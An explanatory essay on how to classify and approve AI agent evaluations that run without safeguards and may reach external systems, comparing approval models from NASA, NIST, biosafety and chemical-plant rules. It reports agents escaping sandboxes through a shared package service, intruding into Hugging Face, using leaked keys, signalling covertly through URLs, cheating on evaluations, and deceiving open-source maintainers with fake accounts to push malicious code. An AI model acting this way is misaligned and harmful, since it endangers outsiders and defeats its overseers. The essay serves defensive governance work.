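# Who should review and approve AI safety tests before agents are connected to external systems

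## What a safety test setup is and what it means to approve one

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and many of those tests now involve agents. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Testers often switch off protections that a finished product would have, to learn what the agent can do without them. In 2026, agents in several such tests reached other organisations' computers.

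Suppose an engineer is ready to run the next test, in which the agent will be able to reach other systems. Any answer to who must approve the test first also has to say what that person is approving. This is hard because several teams control different parts of the test.

### Why testers remove the safeguards

Developers test a model before release because they cannot choose sensible safeguards until they know what it can do, according to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 intrusion by its agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Governments also rely on such tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates AI models, looks for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It has completed more than 40 assessments, and every major American developer takes part voluntarily, according to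 Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Released models usually come with classifiers, separate filters that read the model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited work such as writing malware. If a tester leaves the filters on and the agent fails to break into a practice machine, she cannot tell whether the agent lacked the skill or a filter stopped it. So testers turn the filters off. OpenAI does this to estimate the most a model could do. CAISI often receives models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, turns filters off by arrangement with developers, and its *Incident Report* calls this common practice in the field.

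"Safeguards disabled" can mean different things, so an approver who reads it on a form does not yet know what she is permitting. In the tests that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers, Claude models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. OpenAI's agents ran without the company's deployed cyber safeguards, standing instructions to the model and automatic review systems.

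She also needs to know what will replace the safeguards during a test that runs without them. Anthropic says the protections on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found, and that testing without them is safe only if the test environment confines the agent.

Testers have reason to remove safeguards that would hide an agent's skill, but a monitor that steps in only when the agent leaves the exercise hides very little. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a monitor, which the company added to its evaluations after the incidents. If an agent tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Whether to allow internet access is harder to decide, because human attackers have it and an agent tested without it may look weaker than it would be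 in an attacker's hands.

### The capture-the-flag exercise

Many tests of hacking ability use a format called capture the flag, which is also used to train human security specialists. The tester hides a piece of text, the "flag", on a practice machine. The tester then gives the agent a fictional scenario and tells it to break into the machine and retrieve the text, without prescribing a method. Scoring is simple because the agent either returns the right text or does not.

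Anthropic began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges, and has since added harder tests. AISI uses cyber ranges, which imitate real networks and require a longer chain of steps.

The format creates an unusual problem for whoever approves the test, because the agent is instructed to attack a computer and the task itself will not restrain the agent. Whether the attack is a legitimate exercise or a real intrusion depends largely on which machines the agent can reach. Test designers also add realistic details on purpose. Anthropic points out that a model therefore could not conclude from a realistic target alone that it has left the simulation.

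The risk from a test also grows with repetition. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a test may consist of thousands of runs. If each run has a small chance p of a serious event, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one event in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found six in which the model broke into a real organisation's systems, or roughly one run in 23,500. At that rate, the chance of at least one break-in is about 0.4% in 100 runs and about 99% in 100,000 runs.

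However, four of the six came from a single challenge, so the risk was probably close to zero in most challenges and far above the average in a few. AISI, which counted attempts as well as successes, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs of one evaluation. An average across a company's whole testing programme is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a particular test, and the approver has to look at how that test is set up.

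### The parts of a test setup

A test setup is everything that determines what an agent can do in a test. The table lists its parts. Published incident accounts describe these parts in more detail than they describe the teams responsible for them, so the last column gives a typical division of labour in a software company. Individual developers will divide the work differently.

| Part | What it settles | Who usually controls it |
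|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model the agent runs on, and at what stage of training | Research |
| Safeguards | Which classifiers, safety training and review systems stay on | Research, with agreement from security |
| Instructions | The task, and what is in and out of bounds | Research, or the outside evaluator that wrote the task |
| Tools | Whether the agent has a command line, a browser or a way to install software | Research chooses, infrastructure supplies |
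| Credentials | Which passwords and keys the agent can use | Infrastructure |
| Network routes | Which machines and services the agent can contact | Infrastructure, or the outside evaluator if the test runs on its machines |
| Monitoring | Who or what watches the agent, and whether they can intervene | Security, or the outside evaluator on its own machines |

An outside evaluator is a company, institute or government body that builds or runs tests on a developer's model. The agent usually works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions within the test. An outbound route is any path by which the agent could still reach an external system. An external system is a computer system outside the test that belongs to someone else or serves real users.

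A sandbox can consist of several systems and be only partly sealed. In OpenAI's account of its own environment, each run had its own container, a small isolated computer with a command line and other tools, while the limits on network traffic were enforced outside the container. Agents sometimes needed to install software, so an internal service supplied the packages and the containers didn't have to contact public sites. Many workloads shared one set of credentials for that service. Another service could give some workloads controlled access to web content. The rules were stricter for some workloads than for others.

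Two tests in such an environment can have quite different outbound routes. Someone who approves "the environment" approves every combination it allows, including some she has never seen. OpenAI introduced the package service partly to reduce outside contact, but it was a shared service through which an agent might reach the outside.

The parts also depend on one another. For example, an instruction telling the agent that it has no internet access is true only if that access has been blocked, and the researcher who writes the instruction usually relies on a colleague or another company to block it.

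### Doing, reviewing, approving and answering

Four different relationships to a test setup often hide behind the statement that a team "owns" it.

The people responsible for the setup build the containers, write the instructions and set the network rules. A reviewer examines the setup and reports what she finds. She may recommend a change, but her findings alone do not permit the test. An approver decides whether the setup may be used. A sign-off is that decision, recorded under her own name and within stated limits. The accountable owner is the one person who must answer for the decision afterwards, even if a reviewer raised no objection.

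One person can hold more than one of these roles. The approver may also be the accountable owner, or may sign on behalf of a senior manager who remains accountable. A small test with no route to external systems hardly needs four people. Problems arise when a role is empty and everyone assumes somebody else fills it.

Reviewing and approving are the easiest pair to confuse, and Anthropic's experience with its training environments, the tasks on which models practise, gives some evidence of the problems this confusion can cause. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, and human reviewers then ruled on the flags. Anthropic found that in some cases the reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Dismissing a flag in practice allowed the environment to stay in use, whether or not the reviewer thought of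 it as approval.

In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of them for problems, asked their owners to repair them, and required a new certification before a repaired environment could be used in another training run. Repairing an environment and approving it for use were therefore separate steps. This procedure is a partial model for the decision our engineer needs, because it covers training rather than testing and Anthropic does not say which role issues the certification.

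If a sign-off states its limits, the engineer knows when she has to ask for approval again. For example, it might cover only one model version, with specified tools, no outbound route and at most 500 runs. Without limits, the approval covers whatever the setup later becomes.

One reason to require a decision before a test starts, rather than rely on people to watch and step in, is that people cannot watch very closely. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible. Companies instead rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, as Krishnan (2026) reported from the hearing in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

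### How four teams can finish their work and leave a gap

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to run a capture-the-flag test on a new model. An outside evaluator designs the challenge and tells the agent in its instructions that there is no internet access, because the developer's specification describes the sandbox as closed. The research team picks the model version and gets permission to switch off its classifiers. The infrastructure team supplies its standard container, which installs software through an internal package service. The security team reviewed that container in March and found no outbound route.

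In May the infrastructure team changes the package service so that it can fetch missing software from the public internet, which another project needs. The team tests and announces the change, but nobody connects it with the capture-the-flag test because no one has been assigned to check for such effects. When the test runs in June, an agent that cannot find the flag on the practice network tries the package service and reaches the internet.

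Afterwards, all four teams can show that they did what was asked of them. The evaluator followed the specification, research had permission, infrastructure tested its change, and the security review was accurate on the day it was done. A second reviewer for each part would probably have found nothing wrong either, because each part was sound by itself. The fault came from combining the parts, and it appeared only after the security review. The developer needed one person responsible for examining the setup that would actually run in June and deciding whether to allow it.

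### Three failures that need different owners

The invented example involves a route left open by mistake. Agents also get out in other ways, and an owner who could prevent one kind of failure may be unable to prevent another.

A route to the internet can be left open by mistake, so that the real setup differs from the one people believe they have. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, a misconfiguration that neither the company nor its evaluation partner had noticed gave Claude models live internet access. Such a fault exists before the agent does anything, so a check can find it. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path before the start among the measures that could have helped. This check naturally belongs to whoever must confirm that the setup about to run matches the approved one.

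**The agent breaks out of a correctly configured setup.** In this failure, the setup matches its description, but the people who relied on it underestimated the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service, reached the internet and then compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Comparing the configuration with the plan would not have revealed that flaw. Whoever owns the approval decision needs to be able to judge how well the barriers will hold against the particular model being tested, and to limit what the agent could do if one fails.

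An accountable owner can answer for the sandbox's reliance on a single service without having known of the flaw. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) traces the incident to OpenAI's own decisions, including the design of the testing. Public Citizen is an American consumer advocacy group campaigning on the issue, but it seems right on this point, because people at OpenAI chose to connect the sandbox to that service and to run the agents without their usual safeguards.

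In a test in July 2026, AISI deliberately gave agents open internet access, and some of them acted against real people and organisations. Because the access was intended, a search for unintended routes would not have flagged it. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. Checking the instructions could have caught that mistake but would not have removed the danger, because in some runs agents overstepped even with the instructions they needed. The larger weakness was the judgement that the access was worth the risk, which is the approver's responsibility. AISI had considered the trade-off acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit it quickly enough as models improved. It now requires an active justification for internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating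 dangerous capabilities* (2026), which announced on 1 October 2026 that most evaluations could resume, mentions work on how AISI makes decisions about risk as well as technical changes.

Real cases mix these failures. OpenAI granted access to the package service on purpose, and the agents then forced a way through it. The model's behaviour also matters in every case. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the fit between what a model does and what its developers intend, but conceded that the line between the two is not sharp. In a later assessment, it added that its auditing before release had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity". An open route explains how an agent could reach a stranger's computer, but not why one of the models kept attacking after recognising that the system was real. The person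 who signs therefore needs the research team's estimate of how well the agent can hack and any evidence of how it behaves once it finds a way out.

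## Which setups need approval, and at what level

A large AI developer runs too many tests for its senior staff to examine each one closely. If executives had to approve every setup, they would soon approve some without reading them, but if they reviewed none, dangerous tests would get the same quick look as harmless ones. The company therefore has to sort tests before anyone reviews them in detail. The engineer who wants to run the test will usually do the sorting, so the rules must be easy to apply and hard to evade.

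### What makes one test riskier than another

The engineer can start with the model's capability, because a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain the current one. AISI (2026) reports that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, at least in its own narrow set of tasks. A test may therefore need a higher approval level when the model changes, even if the rest of the setup stays the same.

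She should list each missing safeguard separately. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI compared the plain instructions it gives to research models with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the Codex setup could cut a model's tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. A team that has to switch off the filters may still be able to keep much of the protection that instructions provide.

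An agent can reach the systems its outbound routes allow, and its credentials determine what it can do there. A form that lists only company-issued credentials will understate the risk. OpenAI's agents found other people's keys exposed on the public internet and used them, so it seems safer to assume that any agent with open internet access will have some credentials.

The task matters too. Anthropic considers cyber tests unusually likely to produce out-of-scope behaviour, because models do better on them if they keep probing their surroundings and working around obstacles. But agents can also attack systems during tasks unrelated to hacking. In May 2026, during an OpenAI training run, an agent couldn't reach the linked files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to break through the internal package service to get them.

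The engineer should also ask whether the agent can finish the task by permitted means. The set of 898 hacking exercises that OpenAI was using before the Hugging Face intrusion included 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved exercises made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. On those figures, an unsolved exercise was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

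The risk depends on both the number of runs and their length. OpenAI found that the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to probe its sandbox. A few hundred very long runs could carry more risk than several thousand short ones.

The last consideration is who would be harmed if the agent escaped the test environment. If it damages the developer's own servers, the loss falls mainly on the company that chose to run the test. If it reaches the open internet, it may instead harm a small business or a volunteer who maintains free software and has never heard of the test.

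### Why "connected or not" is a poor test

Asking only whether an agent has internet access would have misclassified OpenAI's July tests, though it would be much simpler. The agents in those tests had no direct access, but they got out by exploiting the package service.

The service had a connection that the sandbox lacked. The engineer therefore has to list every service the agent can contact and every system those services can contact. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and now warns about paths through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links.

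Asking only whether an agent is connected also lumps together very different kinds of access. One agent might read saved copies of a few reference pages, while another can open accounts, send email and upload files. Only the second can easily bother a stranger. Reading isn't entirely safe either, since OpenAI saw agents pass messages to one another by writing them into web addresses.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic now require

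Under a new rule, OpenAI uses technical controls to block high-risk or untrusted workloads (jobs such as tests and training runs) from reaching the internet, either directly or through another system. The one exception is a service that supplies stored internet content, which these workloads may use when a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads may also use the service, including to fetch live pages, but only case by case. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that high-risk workloads can still reach.

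OpenAI states this rule without specifying what makes a workload high-risk or who decides each case. Because the rule is strict once someone has classified a test, much depends on that classification.

Anthropic first considers the kind of test. Its default is that every cyber test should run offline, except for a single connection to the model, whose keys are stored outside the sandbox. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and says it follows them internally.

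Some tests may need internet access. When an outside evaluator wants it for an unreleased model, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go beyond their declared scope. This condition is sensible, but it doesn't address whether the test needs live access at all or who might be affected before a run is halted. AISI now requires a justification for the access itself. An approver would want that justification as well as evidence that the evaluator can reliably detect and halt out-of-scope runs.

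OpenAI also said it would review its procedures for outside testing of its models, including how it assesses evaluators' requests for internet access, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

### An illustrative scheme with three levels

The following scheme is an illustration and not any company's policy.

Level 1 is for setups with the usual safeguards on, no route out of the sandbox and no credentials for external systems. The head of the testing team can approve a whole family of such tests with one signature.

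Level 2 is for setups with one major source of risk. The agent may have a limited route out with its safeguards on, or it may run without safeguards in a sandbox with no route out. A senior person outside the testing team signs off on each test.

Level 3 covers setups that are missing safeguards and have any route to outside systems, even an indirect one. It also covers any test that gives an agent credentials for an external system. An executive approves the setup after someone independent of the project has reviewed it.

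A setup moves up one level if the model is much stronger than any the sandbox has held before, or if nobody has confirmed that the agent can finish the task by permitted means. Each approval covers a set number of runs, and a team that wants more has to ask again. A small number of runs never lowers the level, because a single run can be enough to harm someone. Under a points system, a short test with an open route could be rated moderate because it has so few runs.

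| Sample test | Setup | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet exercises | Released model, safeguards on, no route out, all files supplied, 5,000 runs | 1 | The agent has little reason to attack anything and no known way to reach an external system |
| Web research | Released model, safeguards on, live pages through a filtered service, no accounts, 200 runs | 2 | The agent can reach external systems, but only in a limited way and with its safeguards on |
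| Capture the flag | Unreleased model, filters off, no direct internet, shared package service, 2,000 runs | 3 | The task rewards attacks, and the package service may be a route out |
| Cyber range with open internet | Unreleased model, filters off, unrestricted access, 20 runs | 3 | The agent can reach strangers from the first minute |

The scheme ranks the capture-the-flag test above the web research, but the company would rank them the other way round if it asked only about internet access. The engineer can bring the capture-the-flag test down to Level 2 by copying the necessary packages into the sandbox beforehand and cutting off the service. I expect much of the benefit of a scheme like this to come from such changes, because teams would have a reason to close routes they don't need.

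Teams would also have a reason to describe their tests as safer than they are. It would help to count any unanswered question on the form as the riskier answer, and to have someone outside the team regularly re-sort a sample of the Level 1 tests.

### AISI's tests of July 2026

The cyber range setup in the last row resembles an AISI test that went wrong. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs in total. Virtual machines (simulated computers) kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and none of the agents tried to break out.

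The agents ran without the developers' filters, and AISI had deliberately given them open internet access, partly so that they could download tools. AISI had not "explicitly told" the agents what they were forbidden to do online, according to Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. The worst sequence came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. It searched the internet for words from its fictional scenario and found a real open-source project, which it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. The change it then proposed to the project contained malicious code.

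The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, were real people. The agent researched them, emailed them under false names and created a second account to vouch for its work. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used the second account to support the denial. The episode lasted about a day and a half, according to a timeline from AISI's technical report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces.

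A maintainer refused the change. AISI says the most serious attempts failed, and it has found no resulting real-world harm. However, the suspicious member of the public had run the code in their own isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to it. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

In its incident report, AISI does not name anyone who authorised the internet access. It describes open access as standard in its cyber testing, which suggests that nobody had to make a separate decision about this test, although AISI doesn't say so. There was a recent reason to make one, because on 21 July, four days before the behaviour began, AISI had published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is very different from deceiving a stranger, but both involve an agent ignoring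 the intended limits of its task.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised that, before resuming them, it would control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they run, and redesign the tests and their environments on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit. On 1 October, AISI said it had made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency.

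### What 10 runs in 122 imply for the next batch

AISI's figures give approvers a rate they rarely have: for one kind of setup, unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). If an evaluator plans 20 more runs, each independent and with the same chance of an unsanctioned action, the chance of at least one run with such an action is 1 − (112/122)^20, or about 82%.

The runs differed, though. AISI gives separate totals for two of the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its unsanctioned actions in a single run, so the other nine bad runs must have involved Mythos 5.

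| Model | Runs | Bad runs | Rate | Chance of at least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 82% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 44% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | Unclear |

The other five models had no trouble in 44 runs, but that does not rule out a true trouble rate of 6.6%. At that rate, all 44 runs would be clean about one time in 20, and a batch of 20 runs would have a 74% chance of including at least one with trouble.

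The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it left. CyberScoop reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused another agent's access tokens, so its one bad run might have gone differently if it had run first.

When runs influence one another, the 82% figure can overstate the chance of trouble, but the possible damage is greater. In the extreme case, where all 20 runs in a batch go the same way, the chance of any trouble would be only 8%, but it would mean 20 bad runs at once.

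The rate may not apply to other tests. The faulty instructions in some of AISI's runs probably raised it. METR (2026) said in August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its own tests, although it had completed only an initial scan.

Even an 8% chance that a batch of tests leads to attacks on strangers is too high for routine approval, so an approver doesn't need a precise figure to choose a level here.

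### Whether live access is worth the risk

The best argument for live access is that an offline test may underestimate what a model can do. If a developer relies on a low score and releases the model with weak safeguards, many more people could be hurt than in any test.

Live tests can also uncover behaviour that nobody thought to look for. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the Mythos 5 episode its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the behaviour came to light because someone was watching, which is the purpose of testing.

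Testers gain the knowledge from these tests while other people carry part of the risk. The maintainers of that project never agreed to take part and could not have known they were dealing with an experiment. Better monitoring reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a harmful message can reach someone before a monitor reacts. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, argued for strong safeguards from the outset and warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

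Testers can also get much of the benefit in other ways, such as putting tools in the sandbox before the test starts and supplying reference material from stored copies. They can even use simulations to study attacks on outsiders without involving any. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

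An agent in a simulation may act differently if it suspects its surroundings are fake. The July tests had the same problem even though the agents were on the real internet, because their task was fictional and AISI still cannot say when they understood that their actions were real. The tests therefore didn't settle how agents act when they believe their actions are real, which had seemed the strongest reason for live access.

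An approver most needs to know how much live access changes the test result. AISI does not compare scores with and without it in the incident report. If the difference is small, the test can run offline. If it is large, the team should be able to say which sites or services account for it, and the approver can consider allowing only those. On the evidence so far, I find it very hard to justify giving an agent access to the whole internet when it has been told to attack a fictional target and has no filters to stop it from attacking a real one.

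## Who should hold the power to approve

Under the three-level scheme, an executive decides whether to approve the capture-the-flag test after someone independent of the project has reviewed the setup. The company could instead give that decision to the research lead, the security team, a safety team, a committee or the board of directors. These candidates know different things about the test, and a delay would hurt some of them far more than others.

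No AI developer appears to have published a comparison of approvers. The most useful evidence comes from spaceflight, government computing, biology and chemical plants, where people have argued for decades about who should give approval.

### Six candidates

| Candidate | What it knows | What it loses from delay | Can it refuse? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | The task, the model and the reason for the test | Her own deadline, and perhaps the model's release date | Yes, but she would be refusing her own project | Accepts a doubtful setup as good enough |
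| Security team | Networks, credentials and the ways attackers get out | Very little | Only if the company gives it that power | Refuses too much, or misjudges how the model will behave |
| Safety team outside the research line | The model's abilities and past behaviour | Little, unless it asked for the test | Yes, if research does not control its budget and careers | Depends on researchers for information and loses touch with the engineering |
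| Cross-functional committee | Something about every part, through its members | Varies by member | Yes, by vote or by failing to agree | Each member assumes that another one checked |
| Named executive | What others tell her, and the company's priorities | Launch dates and revenue | Yes, on her own authority | Signs a summary that she cannot check |
| Board of directors | The company's overall exposure | Little from any one test | Yes, but it meets too rarely to judge each setup | Approves a whole programme in general terms |

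If a safety team outside the research line approves tests, its independence depends on who asked for the particular result and who decides its members' pay. Tests without safeguards are often safety research themselves. If the safety team commissioned the test to learn whether the model can hack, it wants the answer as much as any research lead would.

The board is too far from the technical work to judge whether a package service might leak, but it can set binding limits on executives in advance, which they would find hard to impose on themselves.

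### Why the approver should not need the result

Let B be the value of a test's result to the company, p the chance that the test harms outsiders, and H the cost of that harm. Someone who weighed everything fairly would approve the test if B > pH. An approver who feels only a fraction s of the harm will approve it if B > spH.

Suppose a test would produce a result worth $1 million but has a 2% chance of doing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $2 million, so the test should not go ahead. A research lead who feels a tenth of the harm counts it as $200,000 and approves the test.

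Now suppose engineers cut the chance of an accident to 0.1%, reducing the expected damage to $100,000. The test is now well worth running. But a security officer who would take all the blame for an accident, and only a twentieth of the credit for the result, weighs $100,000 against $50,000 and refuses to approve it.

Nobody can estimate these quantities this precisely, but the calculation shows that replacing an eager approver with a cautious one may only swap one bias for another. The company would do better to ask the security officer how large the risk is and someone else whether the result justifies that risk.

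### NASA's safety staff depended on the people they checked

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam insulation had struck the wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without the evidence those images could have provided.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the loss of the shuttle Columbia partly to how NASA had organised its safety staff. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a commission had urged NASA to set up a safety office with direct authority, independent of the programmes it oversaw. NASA set up the office but gave its head no direct authority. Safety staff at the field centres still got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. Government auditors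 criticised this in 1990, but NASA had not changed it by the time Columbia was lost.

The investigators wanted an independent engineering authority to own all technical requirements and all waivers, or permissions to depart from them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The new authority would analyse hazards across the whole shuttle system and verify that each launch was ready. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

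The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held up as models three safety programmes that had largely avoided accidents. The US Navy set up one of them to protect submarines against flooding after it lost the Thresher in 1963. The Navy's separate reactor programme had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In the third, the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, verified rockets for the US Air Force and sent a formal letter when it judged one ready. Air Force launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector.

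The gap in failure rates is suggestive at best, because the two groups of rockets surely differed in more than who checked them. Besides signing letters, the checker followed each rocket from design to launch, with about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. An AI company that appoints three reviewers and gives them no access to the network should not expect similar results.

The Navy's reactor programme also shows that independence does not require an outside office to watch the engineers. The engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, and they are separate from the managers who worry about cost. Their director serves at least eight years, which makes it harder to remove one who keeps refusing approval. In this arrangement, the approver's knowledge of the system seems to matter as much as her freedom from schedule pressure.

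NASA at first followed the recommendation closely, giving authority over technical requirements to individual senior engineers who were paid from a central pool. On matters of human safety, these engineers had equal standing with programme managers, and disagreements could go up to headquarters. In 2006 a new administrator moved this authority back into the ordinary engineering departments but kept it outside the programme manager's chain of command. Three parties then had to certify each flight. The technical authority certified that the requirements would support safe operation, the programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and the safety office certified that the manager had complied.

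An AI company could copy those three statements almost word for word. The rest of the comparison is weaker. A shuttle took months to prepare, while an infrastructure team can change a test environment in an afternoon. NASA's dispute was mostly about schedule versus safety, but in an argument over an AI test, both sides may claim with some justification to be defending safety. The people most at risk from a shuttle failure were astronauts who had volunteered knowing the work was dangerous.

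### A federal official signs for the risk

Under the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, a single senior "authorizing official" decides whether a federal agency may operate a computer system. The official reads evidence that includes the security plan, an assessor's report on whether the protections work, and a list of weaknesses still to fix. The official can attach conditions or refuse. Staff may prepare the decision, but the official may not delegate the decision itself.

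Her authorization either expires on a set date or continues under regular monitoring, with reviews at intervals the agency sets. A significant change to the system can reopen the decision.

The authorizing official is often not independent. ATO Pathways, a guide to these authorizations, reproduces the government's guidance that authorizing officials have budgetary oversight, so she may well pay for the system and need it to work. Under the framework, the independent party is the assessor who examines the system's protections for her. The federal government thus prefers an approver with a stake in the mission, provided that an independent assessor has supplied the facts.

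The framework also covers protections that many systems share, called "common controls". Rise8, a software company, quotes its rule that an official must authorise these in much the same way as a system. A shared package service would be a common control, so an official would have to authorise it, and the approver of each test that used the service would be relying on that authorisation.

Two organisations must both agree before connecting their systems. NIST's original 2002 guidance describes one document that sets the connection's technical and security requirements and another that defines each organisation's responsibilities. Either organisation may disconnect immediately in an emergency. NIST's *Managing the Security of Information Exchanges*, which replaced that guidance in 2021, extends this approach to other ways of exchanging information. Agencies decide how often to review these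 agreements.

This would suit a test where the agent is meant to reach a particular external system, because the system's owner could see the plan, set conditions and keep the power to disconnect. It would not protect strangers whom the agent might contact unexpectedly. For example, the maintainers whom an agent deceived in AISI's July tests could not have signed an agreement, because they did not know about the test.

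The federal model has another weakness when a company adopts it. The federal official explicitly accepts risk to "individuals, other organizations, and the Nation" as an officer of a government that answers to those people. A company executive can accept risk to her company's servers and reputation, but a hospital whose computers the agent might attack has not authorized her to accept risk on its behalf.

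### Biologists put their neighbours on the committee

When American biologists began to modify genes, they faced the problem that their work could put outsiders at risk. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, has guidelines that bind every institution it funds for such work. They require a local biosafety committee of at least five members, at least two of whom have no other tie to the institution. Virginia Tech, for instance, assigns these members to represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment.

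The scientist who leads a project sends the committee a protocol that covers the organisms, the genetic material and the proposed containment. The committee decides whether to approve it, and members involved in the project may not take part in the approval. The NIH director must also approve the riskiest class of experiment before work begins. Some lower-risk experiments may start when the scientist submits the paperwork, according to an NIH brochure for researchers. Under the guidelines, committees should review ongoing work periodically, and institutions largely decide how long an approval lasts.

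These committees show that a group can hold a veto, and that outsiders can be present when it decides. Scientists also have a clear reason to comply, since their institution could lose its funding. No funder has similar power over the large AI companies.

The idea of a surrounding community fits AI tests poorly. People who live near a laboratory are roughly those an escaped organism would reach first. But an agent on the internet might reach a business on another continent, and two residents of San Francisco cannot speak for the owner of that business. An outside member could still ask who would be hurt, which insiders may have stopped asking.

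Containment differs too. Biology laboratories choose among established levels of physical containment. Unlike bacteria, a language model can examine its sandbox, try one way out after another, and use advice that an earlier agent left behind. A committee that approves a written protocol would miss much of this unless it also included someone who understood the network.

### Chemical plants say what must be true before startup

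US rules for chemical plants concentrate on evidence. The eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* sets out a review that an employer must perform before starting a new plant, or one that it has changed significantly. The review must confirm four things before the chemicals go in:

- The builders have followed the design specifications.
- Adequate procedures for safety, operation, maintenance and emergencies are in place.
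- The employer has analysed the hazards of a new plant and dealt with the recommendations, or has followed its procedure for changes to an existing one.
- Every worker who will operate the process has finished training.

The rule places the duty on "the employer" and doesn't specify who must sign. The California Labor Code also requires knowledgeable operating employees to take part. These employees know how the plant runs, but their participation doesn't settle who is accountable for the decision.

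The review does not expire, but a new one is due when a modification is large enough to change the plant's safety information. The employer must also update the hazard analysis at least every five years and have a procedure for approving any change other than a replacement part that meets the original specification. The employer issues a separate permit for welding and similar work near a hazardous process, which names the object to be worked on and the authorised dates.

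Several of these details would be useful to an AI company. The eCFR counts interconnected vessels as a single process, so a reviewer can't approve one tank without considering the pipe that connects it to the next. Similarly, a sandbox and the package service it depends on would count as one setup. The welding permit is a good pattern for a sign-off because it covers a particular job on particular days. A new model version should rarely count as a replacement part, even if it works with the same software.

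The comparison fails because the hazards are different. Chemists can look up how toxic or reactive a substance is, and it will behave the same way next year. A new model has no such data sheet, and its abilities are often what the test is meant to measure. Many generations of models would appear in the five years between analyses. The rule also defines a catastrophe as a serious danger to employees in the workplace, but the tests of 2026 endangered people outside it.

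Making a review mandatory doesn't ensure that it is done properly. Chemical Processing's *Perform A Proper Pre-Startup Safety Review* (2018) warns that time and budget pressures often tempt plants to rush or skip the review. A manager whose bonus depends on the startup date is therefore a bad choice to run it.

### Where the arguments pull apart

These cases share four principles. The approver should not need the test's result, the approver should understand the setup, one person should be accountable for the decision, and nobody should accept unlimited risk on behalf of outsiders. All four are sound, but no candidate satisfies them all.

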